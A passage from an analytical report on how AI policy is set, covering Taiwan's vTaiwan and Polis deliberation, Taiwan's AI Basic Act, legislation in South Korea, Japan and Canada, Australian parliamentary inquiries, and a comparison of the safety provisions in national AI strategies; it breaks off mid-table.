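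In the spring of 2014, students in the Sunflower Movement occupied Taiwan's parliament for more than three weeks to stop lawmakers from rushing through a trade agreement with China. After the protest, a government minister asked a community of volunteer programmers to design a way for the public to discuss new laws, and they launched vTaiwan later that year. *Bridging Voting and Deliberation with Algorithms* (Yang and Bachmann, 2025) describes vTaiwan as a decentralised process that connects ministries, elected representatives, experts, companies and citizens.

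A vTaiwan topic starts with a proposal, usually from a ministry. The organisers discuss it with the people it affects, partly to collect good statements for a vote. Anyone can then vote in Polis, software that groups people by how they vote on short statements and finds the statements that all groups support. Next, officials, companies and campaigners meet with facilitators to turn those statements into practical recommendations, according to *Conversation Networks* (2025). A ministry can use the recommendations to draft a regulation or a bill, but no law requires it to.

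The best-known topic is Uber, which arrived in Taiwan in 2013. The government had to decide whether to allow it and how to keep competition with taxis fair. *Deliberative Technology for Alignment* (2023) reports that the organisers first gave information to the people concerned, then invited them to vote and explained how the results would inform policy. Participants disagreed about Uber itself but found common ground on matters such as insurance and licensing. The government later created a category of app-based taxi with licensed drivers. The dispute continued, and Uber suspended its service for two months in 2017 after Taiwan raised the fines for unlicensed transport.

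People often sum up vTaiwan's record with the number 26, but they use it to count different things. Yang and Bachmann write that the process has contributed to 26 pieces of legislation. According to vTaiwan's website in 2018, 26 topics had been discussed and about 80 percent of them had led to government action, which would be roughly 21. The 2018 count is more plausible, because a topic can end in a guideline or in nothing. Neither count shows what ministries would have done without vTaiwan.

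Most of vTaiwan's topics date from 2015 to 2017. *Exploring Generative AI in vTaiwan* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2023), written by members of the vTaiwan community, lists 12 topics for 2015, four for 2016, seven for 2017, none for 2018, and one each for 2019 and 2020. The next entry, from 2023, is about AI. vTaiwan depends on volunteers and on ministries that choose to take part, so its activity can decline without anyone deciding to close it.

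### How Polis finds agreement

Polis works in five steps:

1. Participants see one statement at a time, of up to 140 characters, and choose "agree", "disagree" or "pass". They can add statements of their own but can't reply to anyone else's.
2. The software puts the votes in a table with a row for each participant and a column for each statement. Most cells stay empty, because few people vote on everything.
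3. A table with 100 statements places each participant in a space of 100 dimensions, which nobody can picture. Polis uses principal component analysis to find the two directions along which participants differ most, and plots everyone on that flat map.
4. It then sorts nearby participants into groups by a method called k-means. The software places a centre for each group, assigns each participant to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. It tries between two and five groups and picks the number that separates people best.
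5. Finally, it scores each statement by how well it does in every group.

This last figure is the group-informed consensus score. For each group, Polis takes the number of people who agreed with the statement, adds 1, and divides by the number who voted on it plus 2. It multiplies the results for all the groups:

score = (agrees in group A + 1)/(votes in group A + 2) × (agrees in group B + 1)/(votes in group B + 2) × …

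Suppose that 98 people in one group and 48 in another vote on two statements.

| | Group A (98 voters) | Group B (48 voters) | Total agrees | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement one | 80 agree: 81/100 = 0.81 | 23 agree: 24/50 = 0.48 | 103 | 0.81 × 0.48 = 0.39 |
| Statement two | 69 agree: 70/100 = 0.70 | 34 agree: 35/50 = 0.70 | 103 | 0.70 × 0.70 = 0.49 |

An ordinary poll would show a tie, with 103 supporters for each statement. Polis ranks the second one higher because it has a majority in both groups, whereas the first has a majority only in the larger group.

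Adding 1 to the numerator and 2 to the denominator keeps a few votes from counting too much. If only one person in a group has voted on a statement, and agreed with it, that group contributes 2/3 rather than 1.

The score multiplies the groups' fractions, so any group can keep a statement's score low by rejecting it. If all 48 people in group B rejected a statement, their fraction would be 1/50, and the score could not exceed 0.02 however popular the statement was in group A. This protects minorities, including those with money at stake. If enough employees of AI companies took part and voted alike, they could form their own group and keep a proposal for a strict duty on developers off the list of agreed statements.

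The score also depends heavily on how the software divides participants into groups. If Polis treated the same 146 people as a single group, the two statements would tie again. With five groups, a statement that 70 percent of every group supported would score only about 0.17, so scores from different conversations aren't comparable.

Gelauff (2026), in *It Takes Three to Converse*, studied 119 Polis conversations and found that the opinion groups depend partly on how the software calculates them. Polis updates its groups as votes arrive, and each update starts from the previous one. When Gelauff recalculated the groups from the final votes alone, the number matched the one Polis had reported in only 70 of 112 conversations. Neither result is necessarily better. But Polis always looks for at least two groups, so when a government reports two camps among its citizens, the division may be partly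 a product of the software.

The organisers also have considerable control. In the median conversation they wrote 23 statements before anyone voted, and they can reject statements that participants submit. For part of its history, Polis also showed popular statements more often. After ten votes, its formula gave a statement that everybody supported 121 times the priority of one that everybody opposed, other things being equal. Unpopular ideas had less chance to find supporters, which probably made the public look more agreeable than it was.

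### vTaiwan's discussion of the AI law

In December 2024 vTaiwan and the Taiwan Network Information Center, which manages the country's internet addresses, asked what Taiwan should consider when regulating AI. They wanted input for the AI Basic Act, which the government had published as a draft that July. Yang and Bachmann, who helped design the event, report that 104 people voted using the software Polis, which sorted them into five groups, the most it can report, with an average of about 21 people in each.

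Three days after the online vote closed, 44 people came to a workshop in Taipei. The organisers picked five statements that had divided the online voters. Participants rated each one from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), discussed it, and rated it again.

The discussion changed many participants' views, though not always in favour of regulation. Over half changed their position on whether AI companies should disclose their algorithms and data, and the average score fell from −0.03 to −0.34. The average score for whether governments should prevent AI from reinforcing stereotypes rose from −0.17 to 0.69. Participants were least likely to change their position on whether to let the market deal with AI's effects on industry, with only 30 percent doing so.

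These results are weak evidence of opinion in Taiwan as a whole. The 44 participants chose to take part, and the organisers collected no information on their age, occupation or other characteristics. Participants could also see the results as they voted, and Yang and Bachmann acknowledge that this may have pulled some towards the prevailing view. The workshop may still have given officials useful arguments, since it showed that people who are undecided about compulsory disclosure can turn against it once they hear the objections.

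### The 2024 assembly on AI and online information

The Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda) ran a separate series of discussions. In May 2023, under its first minister, Audrey Tang, it joined the international project Alignment Assemblies, led by the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project. Anthropic and OpenAI were among the partners. The ministry's page *Alignment Assemblies* gives its target as "for everyone to determine the development direction of AI". It also mentions the AI Basic Act, then in preparation, and the ministry's hope of giving policymakers useful information.

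It started with workshops in Taipei and Tainan in August and September 2023 on how AI would affect individuals, communities and the nation. On 23 March 2024, the ministry's digital industries agency held a larger event, an online assembly, with two Taiwanese research institutions and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

Tang recalls that the organisers sent text messages to 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what Taiwan should do about fraudulent advertisements made with generative AI. They then chose 447 people to mirror the population, much as the Belgian assembly's organisers had done by post. Participants met online in groups of ten with an AI facilitator, and an idea went forward only if its author could convince the other nine.

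According to moda, the assembly of about 450 people discussed four subjects. One was whether large platforms should regulate themselves or face more government supervision. The other three were about using AI to analyse threats to information, to help users and to raise standards. Like the questions in Belgium, these three presupposed that AI would be used, and participants had no obvious opportunity to discuss what Taiwan should want from AI in general.

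Tang has described three ideas from the discussion tables: platforms should carry only advertisements with a verified digital signature, they should pay people who lose money to unsigned ones, and the government should slow connections to foreign platforms that ignore these rules. Tang says that in the final vote more than 85 percent of participants were happy with the package and the rest could accept it.

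The ministry's own summary is much vaguer. It lists three outcomes:

- The government should involve the public in AI regulation and set penalties.
- Platforms should offer ways to verify information and stop fraudulent content.
- Platforms should manage information and security so that people can choose trustworthy services.

Both accounts include verification, but the ministry mentions neither compensation for victims nor slower connections. It also describes a discussion among ten experts between the citizens' debate and the list of outcomes, so it is hard to tell who settled the wording. The ministry's press release is short and may have left out the details. But without a full record of the votes, outsiders have to rely on Tang for the most interesting part of the story.

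### Did the assembly reduce fraud?

Tang says the ideas became law two months after the assembly. The Fraud Crime Hazard Prevention Act contains similar measures, including requirements that platforms verify who is paying for an advertisement and share liability for losses if they fail to act. But parliament passed it on 12 July 2024, nearly four months after the assembly. Tang may be thinking of May, when the cabinet approved the bill.

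Seven weeks is a short time for a cabinet to write a complicated bill, so officials had probably started before the assembly met. If so, the participants gave ministers public backing for strict rules for platforms, and perhaps some of the details, but not the original goal of reducing fraud. That backing may have mattered a good deal. Tang presents the assembly as an alternative to censorship from above, and a government can answer accusations of censorship more easily if a cross-section of residents has asked it to regulate advertisements.

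The second claim is that deepfake investment scams fell by more than 94 percent during 2025 and that the problem is "all but solved". Tang attributes the figure to unnamed "official sources". It could refer to advertisements, complaints or money lost, which can move in different directions. For example, a scammer who stops using fake celebrity videos may still cheat people through private messages. Even a real fall of that size could have several causes, such as better detection by the platforms or more police work. The figure should therefore count as Tang's estimate until someone publishes the data behind it.

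The ministry later held an assembly on the use of AI in the public sector, and Tang says it now holds them "for every category of AI risk", with people whom AI systems have harmed. If that is accurate, Taiwan consults the public about AI more regularly than any other country discussed here, but mostly about how to control particular harms.

### From the first draft to the Act

Officials wrote the AI Basic Act through ordinary channels. The National Science and Technology Council, which serves as the government's science ministry, produced the first draft after consulting industry, other government bodies and academics.

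| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 July 2024 | The science council publishes its draft and invites comments until 13 September |
| 2025 | The digital ministry takes over the bill |
| April 2025 | Parliament begins public hearings and committee reviews |
| 28 August 2025 | The cabinet approves its version |
| 23 December 2025 | Parliament passes the Act |
| 14 January 2026 | The Act takes effect |
| 21 May 2026 | The cabinet announces the National AI Strategy Special Committee |
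| 23 June 2026 | The committee meets for the first time |

TIPLO's *Taiwan’s AI Basic Act clears legislature* (2026), a law firm's summary of a ministry press release, gives the dates of the drafting and hearings, and Digital Policy Alert gives those of the comment period. Several legislators proposed their own amendments, and the digital ministry negotiated the text with them. The ministry had been steering the bill, but parliament made the science council the lead authority, according to Focus Taiwan's *AI Basic Act passed, tries to balance AI promotion with social welfare* (2025).

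The draft had 18 articles and seven principles, according to BlockTempo. The final Act has 20 articles and nearly the same seven principles: sustainability and well-being, human autonomy, privacy and data governance, security and safety, transparency and explainability, fairness and non-discrimination, and accountability. "Well-being" seems to have been added after the draft.

### What the Act requires

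The first article of Taiwan's AI Basic Act (*人工智慧基本法*, Presidential Office, 2026) lists the Act's purposes, which include building a "smart nation", developing the AI industry, creating a safe environment for AI, protecting basic rights, improving people's quality of life and making Taiwan more competitive. Parliament didn't rank these objectives or say what should happen when they conflict.

Article 11 partly fills that gap. When laws on AI conflict with other laws, officials should favour the interpretation that promotes new technology and services, as long as it is consistent with the seven principles. This makes innovation the objective and the principles its limits, but those limits are weak in practice. Most of them require "appropriate" disclosure or avoiding bias "as far as possible", so an official who wants to approve a product can usually argue that it meets them.

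The safety provisions vary a good deal in strength.

| Article | Provision | Step on the strength scale |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Seven principles for the government's promotion of AI | 1 |
| 5 | Clear warnings on products that regulators classify as high-risk | 4 or 5, once regulators have classified them and can enforce the duty |
| 16 | A risk classification framework from the digital ministry; rules from the regulator of each sector, which must restrict or ban harmful uses under existing law | 4 or 5, depending on the rules |
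| 17 | Clear liability for high-risk AI, with compensation or insurance | 5, if the government legislates for developers |
| 19 | Risk assessments when the government itself uses AI | 4 |

Only the last of these creates a firm duty without further rules, and it binds public bodies rather than companies. The law firm Baker McKenzie notes that the Act places no immediate operational obligations on the private sector.

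Article 17 also exempts research and development before a system is in use, unless the developer is testing it in a real environment. This sensibly protects laboratories, but it is unclear how the exemption would apply to cases such as OpenAI's breach of Australian government websites. A developer in Taiwan could argue that a model still in training was research, while the website's owner would say that the model had entered a real environment.

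The government has two years from January 2026 to bring its laws into line with the Act. The cabinet set earlier deadlines for public bodies, which had to assess the risks of their own AI by July 2026 and must adopt internal controls within a year, according to Taipei Times. The digital ministry has issued version 1.0 of its risk classification framework, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. Taiwan has started to turn the principles into rules, but regulators have yet to decide whether any of them will bind developers.

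### The strategy committee

Article 6 creates the National AI Strategy Special Committee to coordinate AI policy and adopt national guidelines for AI development. The premier chairs it and chooses members from scholars, industry, civil society groups, ministers, agency heads, and city and county leaders. The committee must meet at least once a year. The science council provides its staff and drafts the guidelines for it to review.

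This arrangement gives the science council the advantage of writing the first draft, as Clifford had in Britain. Outside members can object to a goal in the draft, but a committee that might meet only once a year will struggle to write an alternative. Article 6 reserves seats for organised groups but not for randomly chosen residents.

At the committee's first meeting, Premier Cho Jung-tai said Taiwan would build "sovereign AI" based on local data and democratic values, with education, medicine, finance and justice as the first areas of use, according to CNA's *卓榮泰定調主權AI 應用涵蓋教育醫療金融司法* (2026). The phrase "sovereign AI" does not appear in the Act. The premier added this goal on the day the committee began its work, so its members can hardly have developed it together. Two of them, the mayors of Taipei and Taichung, were absent, 陳 (2026) reported in *卓榮泰主持國家AI戰略委員會首次會議 成員蔣萬安、盧秀燕都缺席*.

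The government had also set numerical targets before the committee met. They belong to its "ten new AI infrastructure" plan, named after the ten major construction projects that helped to industrialise Taiwan in the 1970s. A deputy head of the National Development Council, the cabinet's planning agency, described them in a talk reported by 王 (2026), in *從半導體強國邁向智慧科技國家 詹方冠解析AI新十大建設推動策略*:

- about 20 percent of manufacturers use AI now, and the government wants 50 percent by 2028
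- public computing capacity should rise from 124 to 449 petaflops by 2028 (a petaflop is a quadrillion calculations a second)
- Taiwan should train or recruit 400,000 people with AI skills by 2028

Officials can check their progress on all three, but none of them measures safety. The same talk mentioned the AI Basic Act and the risk framework as part of the plan's foundations, alongside computing power and data. That treats safety rules as supporting the industry's growth, an argument the Canadian government also makes.

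### How far deliberation reached

Article 5 provides the strongest argument that the public shaped the Act. It lists false advertising, misleading information and fabrication among the harms the government should prevent, all close to the subject of the March 2024 assembly. The assembly met four months before the science council published its draft, and the digital ministry had promised to treat the assembly's views as an important reference for AI policy. Article 5 also requires officials to consult interest groups, companies, academics, social organisations and lawyers about tools for testing high-risk AI, which loosely matches the participants' request for public involvement.

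But deepfake fraud was already a prominent problem, and officials could have put it on the list without an assembly. And the duty to consult covers organised groups rather than the public at large. Nobody has published successive drafts that note the source of each change, so the assembly's influence on Article 5 is possible but unproven.

The case is weaker for the Act's main objectives. Baker McKenzie calls the seven principles "internationally prevalent", and similar lists appear in many countries' AI documents, so the science council didn't need to get them from residents. The principles were already in the July 2024 draft, five months before vTaiwan's workshop. Workshop participants turned against compulsory disclosure of algorithms, and the Act doesn't require it, but the draft's principle was already limited to appropriate disclosure.

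Taiwan's growth goals came from the executive, which adopted them before the March 2024 assembly and the Basic Act. The cabinet approved the second edition of its AI Action Plan in 2023. *荷蘭 World Summit AI論壇參訪行程* (王, 2025), a science council official's report on a trip to Amsterdam, describes that plan as starting from industry and aiming to transform the whole economy through AI.

A defender of the Taiwanese approach could call it a reasonable division of labour, in which an elected government sets the overall direction and residents decide how to deal with the harms they meet in daily life, where their experience is most useful. Participants also get a question narrow enough to answer in a day. That seems a fair account of what assemblies do well, but the arrangement falls well short of the digital ministry's promise that everyone would determine the direction of AI.

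In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the industry to slow the development of the most advanced models, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk backed him. Taiwan makes many of the chips those models need, so its residents have a large stake in how fast AI advances. The cabinet's spokeswoman responded by repeating the premier's slogan that "computing power is national power" and promising to continue the infrastructure plan, according to 謝 (2026), in *AI「降速」聲浪！政院：AI發展與應用仍是全球重要趨勢*. An official from the science council added that the government would spend the two years after the Act's passage developing rules on risk and data, but neither official proposed asking the public how fast AI should advance.

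## Parliaments and goals set by law

Taiwan's parliament voted on the country's goals for AI when it passed the AI Basic Act. The parliaments of Australia, Britain and Canada haven't voted on theirs. Ministers in those countries publish the national AI strategies and can replace them without parliament's approval.

### Three ways to set a goal

A parliament can set goals most firmly through a framework law, often called a "basic act". This sets out objectives and principles and usually specifies who must write the detailed plan. Ministers must follow the law until parliament changes it, although a court would struggle to decide whether a government had done enough to meet a goal such as "competitiveness".

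Parliament can also hold an inquiry, in which a committee of members collects evidence, questions witnesses and makes recommendations. The government is expected to reply, but it can reject every recommendation. The British government had two months to answer the Joint Committee on Human Rights after its September 2026 report on AI. The Australian Senate asks for a reply within three months.

The third way is to vote on the strategy itself or on the money for it. Votes on the strategy seem to be rare, but parliaments vote on budgets every year. In countries with British-style parliaments, only ministers can propose new spending, and a government that loses a budget vote usually falls, so its own members seldom vote against the budget. South Korea's National Assembly can cut the budget but needs the government's consent to add to it. Members can therefore cut an AI programme more easily than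 they can fund a goal that ministers left out.

If the strategy is only an executive document, most parliaments can't amend it, delay it or stop ministers from dropping part of it. Parliaments can pass a law that overrides it, but a government with a majority largely decides which bills get debated. Australian ministers could abandon the mandatory guardrails without a vote because parliament had never made them law.

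### South Korea: 19 bills and one Act

South Korea's National Assembly needed two attempts to pass an AI law. In February 2023 a subcommittee merged seven bills into one, based on the principle "permit first, regulate later". Civil society groups and the national human rights commission objected to that principle, and the bill lapsed when the Assembly's term ended in May 2024.

Members of the new Assembly introduced 19 more bills, which the science committee merged. On 26 December 2024 the Assembly passed the result, the AI Basic Act, by 260 votes to one, with three abstentions. The two main parties agreed on almost nothing else at the time, as President Yoon Suk Yeol had declared martial law earlier that month and the Assembly had impeached him.

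The Act's broad objectives are to protect people's rights and dignity, improve their quality of life and make the country more competitive. It also requires the government to produce a basic plan for AI every three years, but leaves the detailed goals to ministers.

The safety duties took effect on 22 January 2026. Companies that supply AI for "high-impact" uses, such as medical care, hiring and loans, must manage its risks, keep a person in charge and be able to explain its results. They must also label AI-generated content. Developers of the largest models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life and report to the science ministry. The government set the threshold for these models at 10<sup>26</sup> calculations during training.

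These duties reach step 5 of the strength scale, but the maximum fine of 30 million won (about US$20,000) is too small to matter much to a large developer. The government also promised not to fine anyone for at least the first year.

Members changed the law a good deal on the second attempt, dropping the permit-first principle and adding the duties on the largest models. Civil society groups still didn't get the list of banned uses they wanted, and the Act exempts AI used only for defence or national security.

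### Japan: a law that orders a plan

Japan's AI promotion law began as a government bill, which the cabinet approved in February 2025 and the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed on 28 May. The law's objectives are to improve people's lives and develop the economy through AI research and use.

The law places almost no duties on developers. Companies should try to use AI actively and must cooperate with government measures, but there is no penalty for refusing. The government can investigate cases where AI has harmed people's rights and then offer guidance. It must also publish guidelines for responsible use, which puts the law at step 2 of the strength scale.

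The most important choices are in a basic plan, which a headquarters made up of the prime minister and the cabinet must draft. The cabinet adopted the first one on 23 December 2025. It covers using AI, building it, making it more trustworthy and adapting society to it. The Diet required the plan by law but doesn't vote on it, so the strategy remains an executive document.

Japan's government needed opposition votes because it had no majority in the lower house, yet parliament left the bill's main provisions unchanged. Committees attached non-binding resolutions on how ministers should apply the law. Members of the governing party had more influence earlier. In 2024 a group of them published a white paper on making Japan the world's most "AI-friendly" country, and the government adopted that aim.

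### Canada: a bill that never reached a vote

Canada's industry ministry, ISED, wrote the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act without a public consultation. The minister, François-Philippe Champagne, introduced it in June 2022 as part of a larger privacy bill.

| | South Korea | Japan | Canada |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the text | Assembly committee, from 19 members' bills | Government | Industry ministry |
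| Objectives | Rights and dignity, quality of life, competitiveness | Better lives and economic growth | Common rules for trade in AI; preventing serious harm |
| Duties on developers | Binding, for high-impact uses and the largest models | Cooperation only | Binding, for "high-impact" systems |
| Highest penalty | 30 million won | None | C$25 million or 5% of global revenue, whichever was greater |
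| Result | In force January 2026 | In force September 2025 | Died January 2025 |

The Canadian bill had the heaviest penalties of the three, but it didn't define its most important term, "high-impact" systems. The government would do that later by regulation, so members of parliament couldn't tell whom they were being asked to regulate. The bill would also have put enforcement under the ministry that promotes the AI industry, with a commissioner who worked for the minister.

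Witnesses criticised these gaps when the House of Commons industry committee studied the bill. Champagne said his department had held more than 300 meetings about it, but these took place after he had introduced it. In November 2023 he proposed long amendments that named seven classes of high-impact system and added duties for general-purpose AI. The committee then had to study what was close to a new bill. It started voting on individual clauses in 2024, got stuck on the privacy sections and never reached the ones on AI.

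On 6 January 2025 Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign. He also had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and every unfinished government bill, including the AI bill. That bill had already spent two and a half years in Parliament, much of it on problems that a consultation in 2021 might have found. Combining it with privacy reform added to the delay, because a dispute over one part held up the other. Canada's later strategy, "AI for All", doesn't revive the bill.

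### Australia's 2024 Senate inquiry

The Senate set up its Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence in March 2024, chaired by Labor senator Tony Sheldon. The committee received 245 submissions and held six public hearings, according to AAP's *Australia needs an AI law to stop copyright ‘pirates’*.

The main recommendation of the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) was a single law for high-risk uses of AI across the whole economy. The senators wanted the law to define high risk by general principles, along with a list of examples that included general-purpose models such as large language models. Developers such as OpenAI would then have come under the high-risk rules whatever their customers did with the models, which is stricter than judging each use separately.

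In *Dissenting report*, Senators McGrath and Reynolds, writing for the conservative Coalition, called AI governance one of the century's greatest policy challenges but didn't want rules that would get in the way of AI's economic opportunities. Senator David Pocock, an independent, wanted the government to "go further, faster".

The Australian Government (2026) took 16 months to reply to the Senate committee's 13 recommendations. By then Labor had won an election and published its National AI Plan without the mandatory guardrails. Ministers grouped the recommendations into themes instead of answering each one, so readers have to infer that the main one was not adopted. The Senate was entitled to a reply but could not require a clear one. Ministers wrote that established laws will "remain the foundation" and that the AI Safety Institute "will not be a regulator". The only recommendations they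 described as accepted came from another inquiry, the royal commission into the robodebt scheme.

### The federal inquiries of 2026

A Senate committee had been examining AI and data centres since May 2026. On 20 August both houses set up a wider inquiry, the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence. The Coalition proposed it (Hastie, Duniam and Violi, 2026, *Establishment of a Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence*), and the government agreed.

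The committee had to cover topics from copyright to national security and report by 30 November, according to *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026). The public had until 14 September to make submissions. A petition on the campaign site GetUp complained that this left only 16 working days and that the committee had one independent member, Kate Chaney. Its author suspected that the two major parties had already settled the findings.

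After OpenAI's breach of Australian government websites became public, the committee sent Prime Minister Anthony Albanese early advice in a letter on 12 October. According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), members wanted independent experts placed inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents. They also wanted security agencies to see new models early, as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia. The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026) reported an accusation that the government had vetted the letter before it was sent. If so, ministers were involved in preparing advice that was meant to be independent of them.

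Four weeks later Albanese announced the new duties on frontier developers, with a regulator that could impose what Xinhua called "significant penalties". The committee may have helped bring this about, but the government's own rapid review had also recommended considering compulsory incident reports. The committee's boldest idea was to station experts inside the companies, which goes further than the outside evaluation that Albanese announced.

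The committee's final report, published in November, has more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* describes several:

- an AI safety regulator, which Albanese had already promised
- payment for creators whose work trains AI models, with penalties for companies that don't comply
- earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI
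- a new parliamentary committee to keep watch on AI

Members also supported data centres and the training of frontier models in Australia, provided that national standards controlled the effects on energy and water, according to Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*. They wanted some of the new computing capacity reserved for Australians. This conditional support for growth is close to the government's position.

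Pocock wrote a 69-page dissent. He wanted a 5 percent levy on data centre revenue and a pause on data centre approvals until strict rules were in place. He said that Australia "must not become the copyright equivalent of the Cayman Islands", as quoted in *Pocock*, an article in the Communist Party of Australia's newspaper.

Pocock and the majority both want creators to be paid, but they disagree about how copyright should achieve this. Pocock would keep the law as it is and enforce it, so that a company has to reach a deal with each owner. The majority wants a new mechanism to make payment easier to enforce. Depending on its design, that mechanism could help a songwriter who can't afford to sue, or it could let companies use work without the owner's permission as long as they pay a fee.

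### South Australia's royal commission

South Australia chose an inquiry outside parliament. Its Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence began on 1 October 2026 and must report by 1 July 2027. The state government chooses a royal commission's members and terms of reference, but the commissioners then work independently and can compel people to give evidence.

Middleton reports that the premier, Peter Malinauskas, announced the commission without consulting his federal colleagues. Malinauskas said he wanted to reassure people by using the "highest level institution" available. The commissioners will look at education, jobs, regulation and public services, and plan to hold hearings and community forums and conduct surveys.

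The chair, Iain Ross, is a former judge and union official who now sits on the central bank's monetary policy board. Christopher Manning is a leading AI researcher at Stanford. The third commissioner, Kate Pounder, received the embargoed National AI Plan while working for OpenAI. The South Australian government's *Royal Commission into Artificial Intelligence announced* (2026) briefly mentions that she "has worked with OpenAI".

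Pounder knows the industry well, and two colleagues can outvote her. But the commission will advise on regulation that could affect a company she recently worked for, so the public should know when that work ended and which discussions she will stay out of.

The state's opposition leader, Ashton Hurn, questioned the A$3 million cost. She said a parliamentary committee had already examined these issues, made 15 recommendations and called for consistent national laws, according to InDaily's *SA govt spearheads AI Royal Commission as cost questioned* (2026). She asked how many of the 15 the government had carried out. Her question was fair, and it applies to Canberra too. Parliament's audit committee asked for a permanent committee on AI in March 2025, according to Medianet (2025). The joint committee made much the same request twice in late 2026.

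### What parliaments are good at

Inquiries put things on the record that might otherwise stay private. OpenAI's Jason Kwon told the joint committee that the company would support compulsory reporting of incidents like the one in June. If OpenAI later lobbies against such a rule, anyone can quote him. The Senate's data centre inquiry heard an allegation that planning officials in New South Wales had not consulted key agencies after a developer threatened legal action, according to The Point's *Developer’s legal threat saw NSW officials bypass consultation on data centre development*. By contrast, officials blacked out dozens of pages before releasing OpenAI's correspondence with the industry department.

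Witnesses don't always cooperate with parliamentary inquiries. In *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, the senator complained that Google, Meta and Amazon "lacked transparency" when they appeared before the Senate committee in 2024.

Parliament also gives people outside the government a platform. Chaney (2026) announced 18 policies in *Seizing the reins on AI* in June 2026, after consulting her constituents and 30 experts. She wanted binding rules for data centres and a requirement that frontier developers be open about their systems. By November, the government had promised versions of both. Her influence is hard to measure because others were asking for the same things, but her proposals were public before news of the OpenAI breach broke, which made them, in Kingdon's terms, a solution waiting for a problem.

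The strongest argument for having parliament set the goals is that its laws can bind people, including future ministers. South Korea's president lost office in 2025, and the AI Basic Act still came into force on schedule under his successor. Australia dropped its guardrails after a change of minister. But a statute can leave the decisive details to the government, as the Korean Act does with its computing threshold, and ministers can then weaken a duty without repealing it.

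### Speed, parties and expertise

Parliaments are often slow, but not always. Japan's Diet passed its AI law in three months, while South Korea took almost three years from its first merged bill to the law taking effect. Japan's law required very little of companies, which probably explains much of the difference. A parliament that wants binding duties will probably face a longer debate, and the technology may change before it ends.

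Party discipline can settle the result before a debate starts. Middleton describes an argument inside Australia's Labor Party between members who wanted legal exemptions to attract AI companies and others who wanted tight control. Albanese stepped in shortly before the party's national conference, so voters couldn't see much of the bargaining.

Party discipline is looser in committees. Seven of the 11 members of Britain's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee belong to the governing party, yet the committee published a list of ten gaps in the government's protections. However, a member risks less by criticising a minister in a report than by voting against the government, and Britain's promised AI bill hasn't appeared.

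A more practical problem is that committees can lack expertise. The AI researcher Toby Walsh wrote that it was "disappointing that the committee didn’t lob a few harder questions" at Kwon. When Walsh appeared as a witness two weeks later, the deputy chair, Senator Jonno Duniam, demanded to know why he hadn't sent the committee those questions beforehand (Brookes, 2026, *Toby Walsh bruises some egos at AI committee hearing*). Duniam had a point, but a committee shouldn't have to rely on a professor to supply its questions. A permanent committee with technical staff would know what to ask, and its members would still be there to follow up when a company's answer turned out to be wrong.

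AI companies have plenty of staff to send to committee hearings. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all sent representatives to Australia for the October hearings, according to The Queenslander's *AI giants fly in as safety, copyright debates heat up* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had visited in March and argued for a copyright exemption. The committee supported frontier training, as the companies wanted, but also recommended penalties for failing to pay creators, which they presumably opposed. Small groups with a strong case had less than four weeks to write a submission, and few could fly anyone in.

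## Whether the origin of a strategy changes its safety provisions

People who argue over who should write a national AI strategy usually assume that the author matters. If they are right, strategies whose agendas came from different sources should have different safety provisions. The table shows six countries' scores on the strength scale. The scores cover measures that a strategy or framework law created, funded or promised, and exclude older rules and general laws such as privacy laws.

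| Country | Agenda origin | Main objective | Strongest safety provision in force | Strongest one promised | Score: in force / promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | Ministers and the industry department | Investment and adoption | AI Safety Institute | Enforceable duties on frontier developers | 3 / 5 |
| United Kingdom | Ministers' brief, filled in by Matt Clifford | Growth and productivity | AI Security Institute | Power for ministers to inspect AI companies and test their systems | 3 / 5 |
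| Canada | Industry department and its minister | Adoption | Canadian AI Safety Institute | Privacy and online safety laws | 3 / 4 or 5 |
| Taiwan | Science council's draft | Innovation and industry | Risk assessments for the government's own AI | Rules and liability for high-risk AI | 4 / 4 or 5 |
| South Korea | Members' bills, merged by a committee | Rights, quality of life and competitiveness | Duties on suppliers of high-impact AI and developers of the largest models | Fines, from 2027 at the earliest | 5 / 5 |
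| Japan | Government and governing party | Growth through AI research and use | Guidelines for responsible use | Nothing stronger | 2 / 2 |

Several of these scores are debatable. South Korea gets a 5 because its law binds developers, but nobody will pay a fine in the first year. Andrews reported for the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that in late 2025 the country's president also recommended loosening some rules so that companies could train models on data more easily. Taiwan's 4 depends on a duty that binds only public bodies. Canada has had a similar duty since 2020, under a Treasury Board directive on automated decisions, and would also score 4 if that directive counted. Japan would rise to 3 if its score included the AI safety institute it opened in February 2024, more than a year before its law. Britain's promised 5 is the most debatable, because a power to inspect companies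 would have no effect until a minister used it.

The three countries with framework laws have the two highest scores and also the lowest. Assigning the six scores at random would give those countries both of the top two one time in five, so the pattern could easily be chance. The scale also partly explains it, because only a law can impose the binding duties at steps 4 and 5.

A worse problem is that the origins hardly differ. In five of the six countries, ministers, officials or the governing party supplied the main objectives. The exception is South Korea, where legislators wrote the text, but they had first drafted a more permissive bill, so their authorship didn't guarantee strict rules. The table includes no strategy whose agenda came from a developer, consultancy or citizens' assembly, so it can't show whether such strategies would be weaker or stronger on safety.

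### Governments choose their authors

Even a table of a hundred countries could mislead, because governments don't choose authors at random. A government that already wants growth will tend to appoint someone who recommends it, and would probably have been lenient with developers no matter who wrote the strategy.

Suppose that 50 governments care mostly about growth and 50 are cautious about AI. Whoever writes the strategy, 20% of the growth-minded governments and 70% of the cautious ones adopt a binding duty on developers. If the growth-minded governments usually choose an author from industry and the cautious ones usually don't, strategies written by industry will include the duty less often, even though the choice of author has no effect.

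| | Author from industry | Other author |
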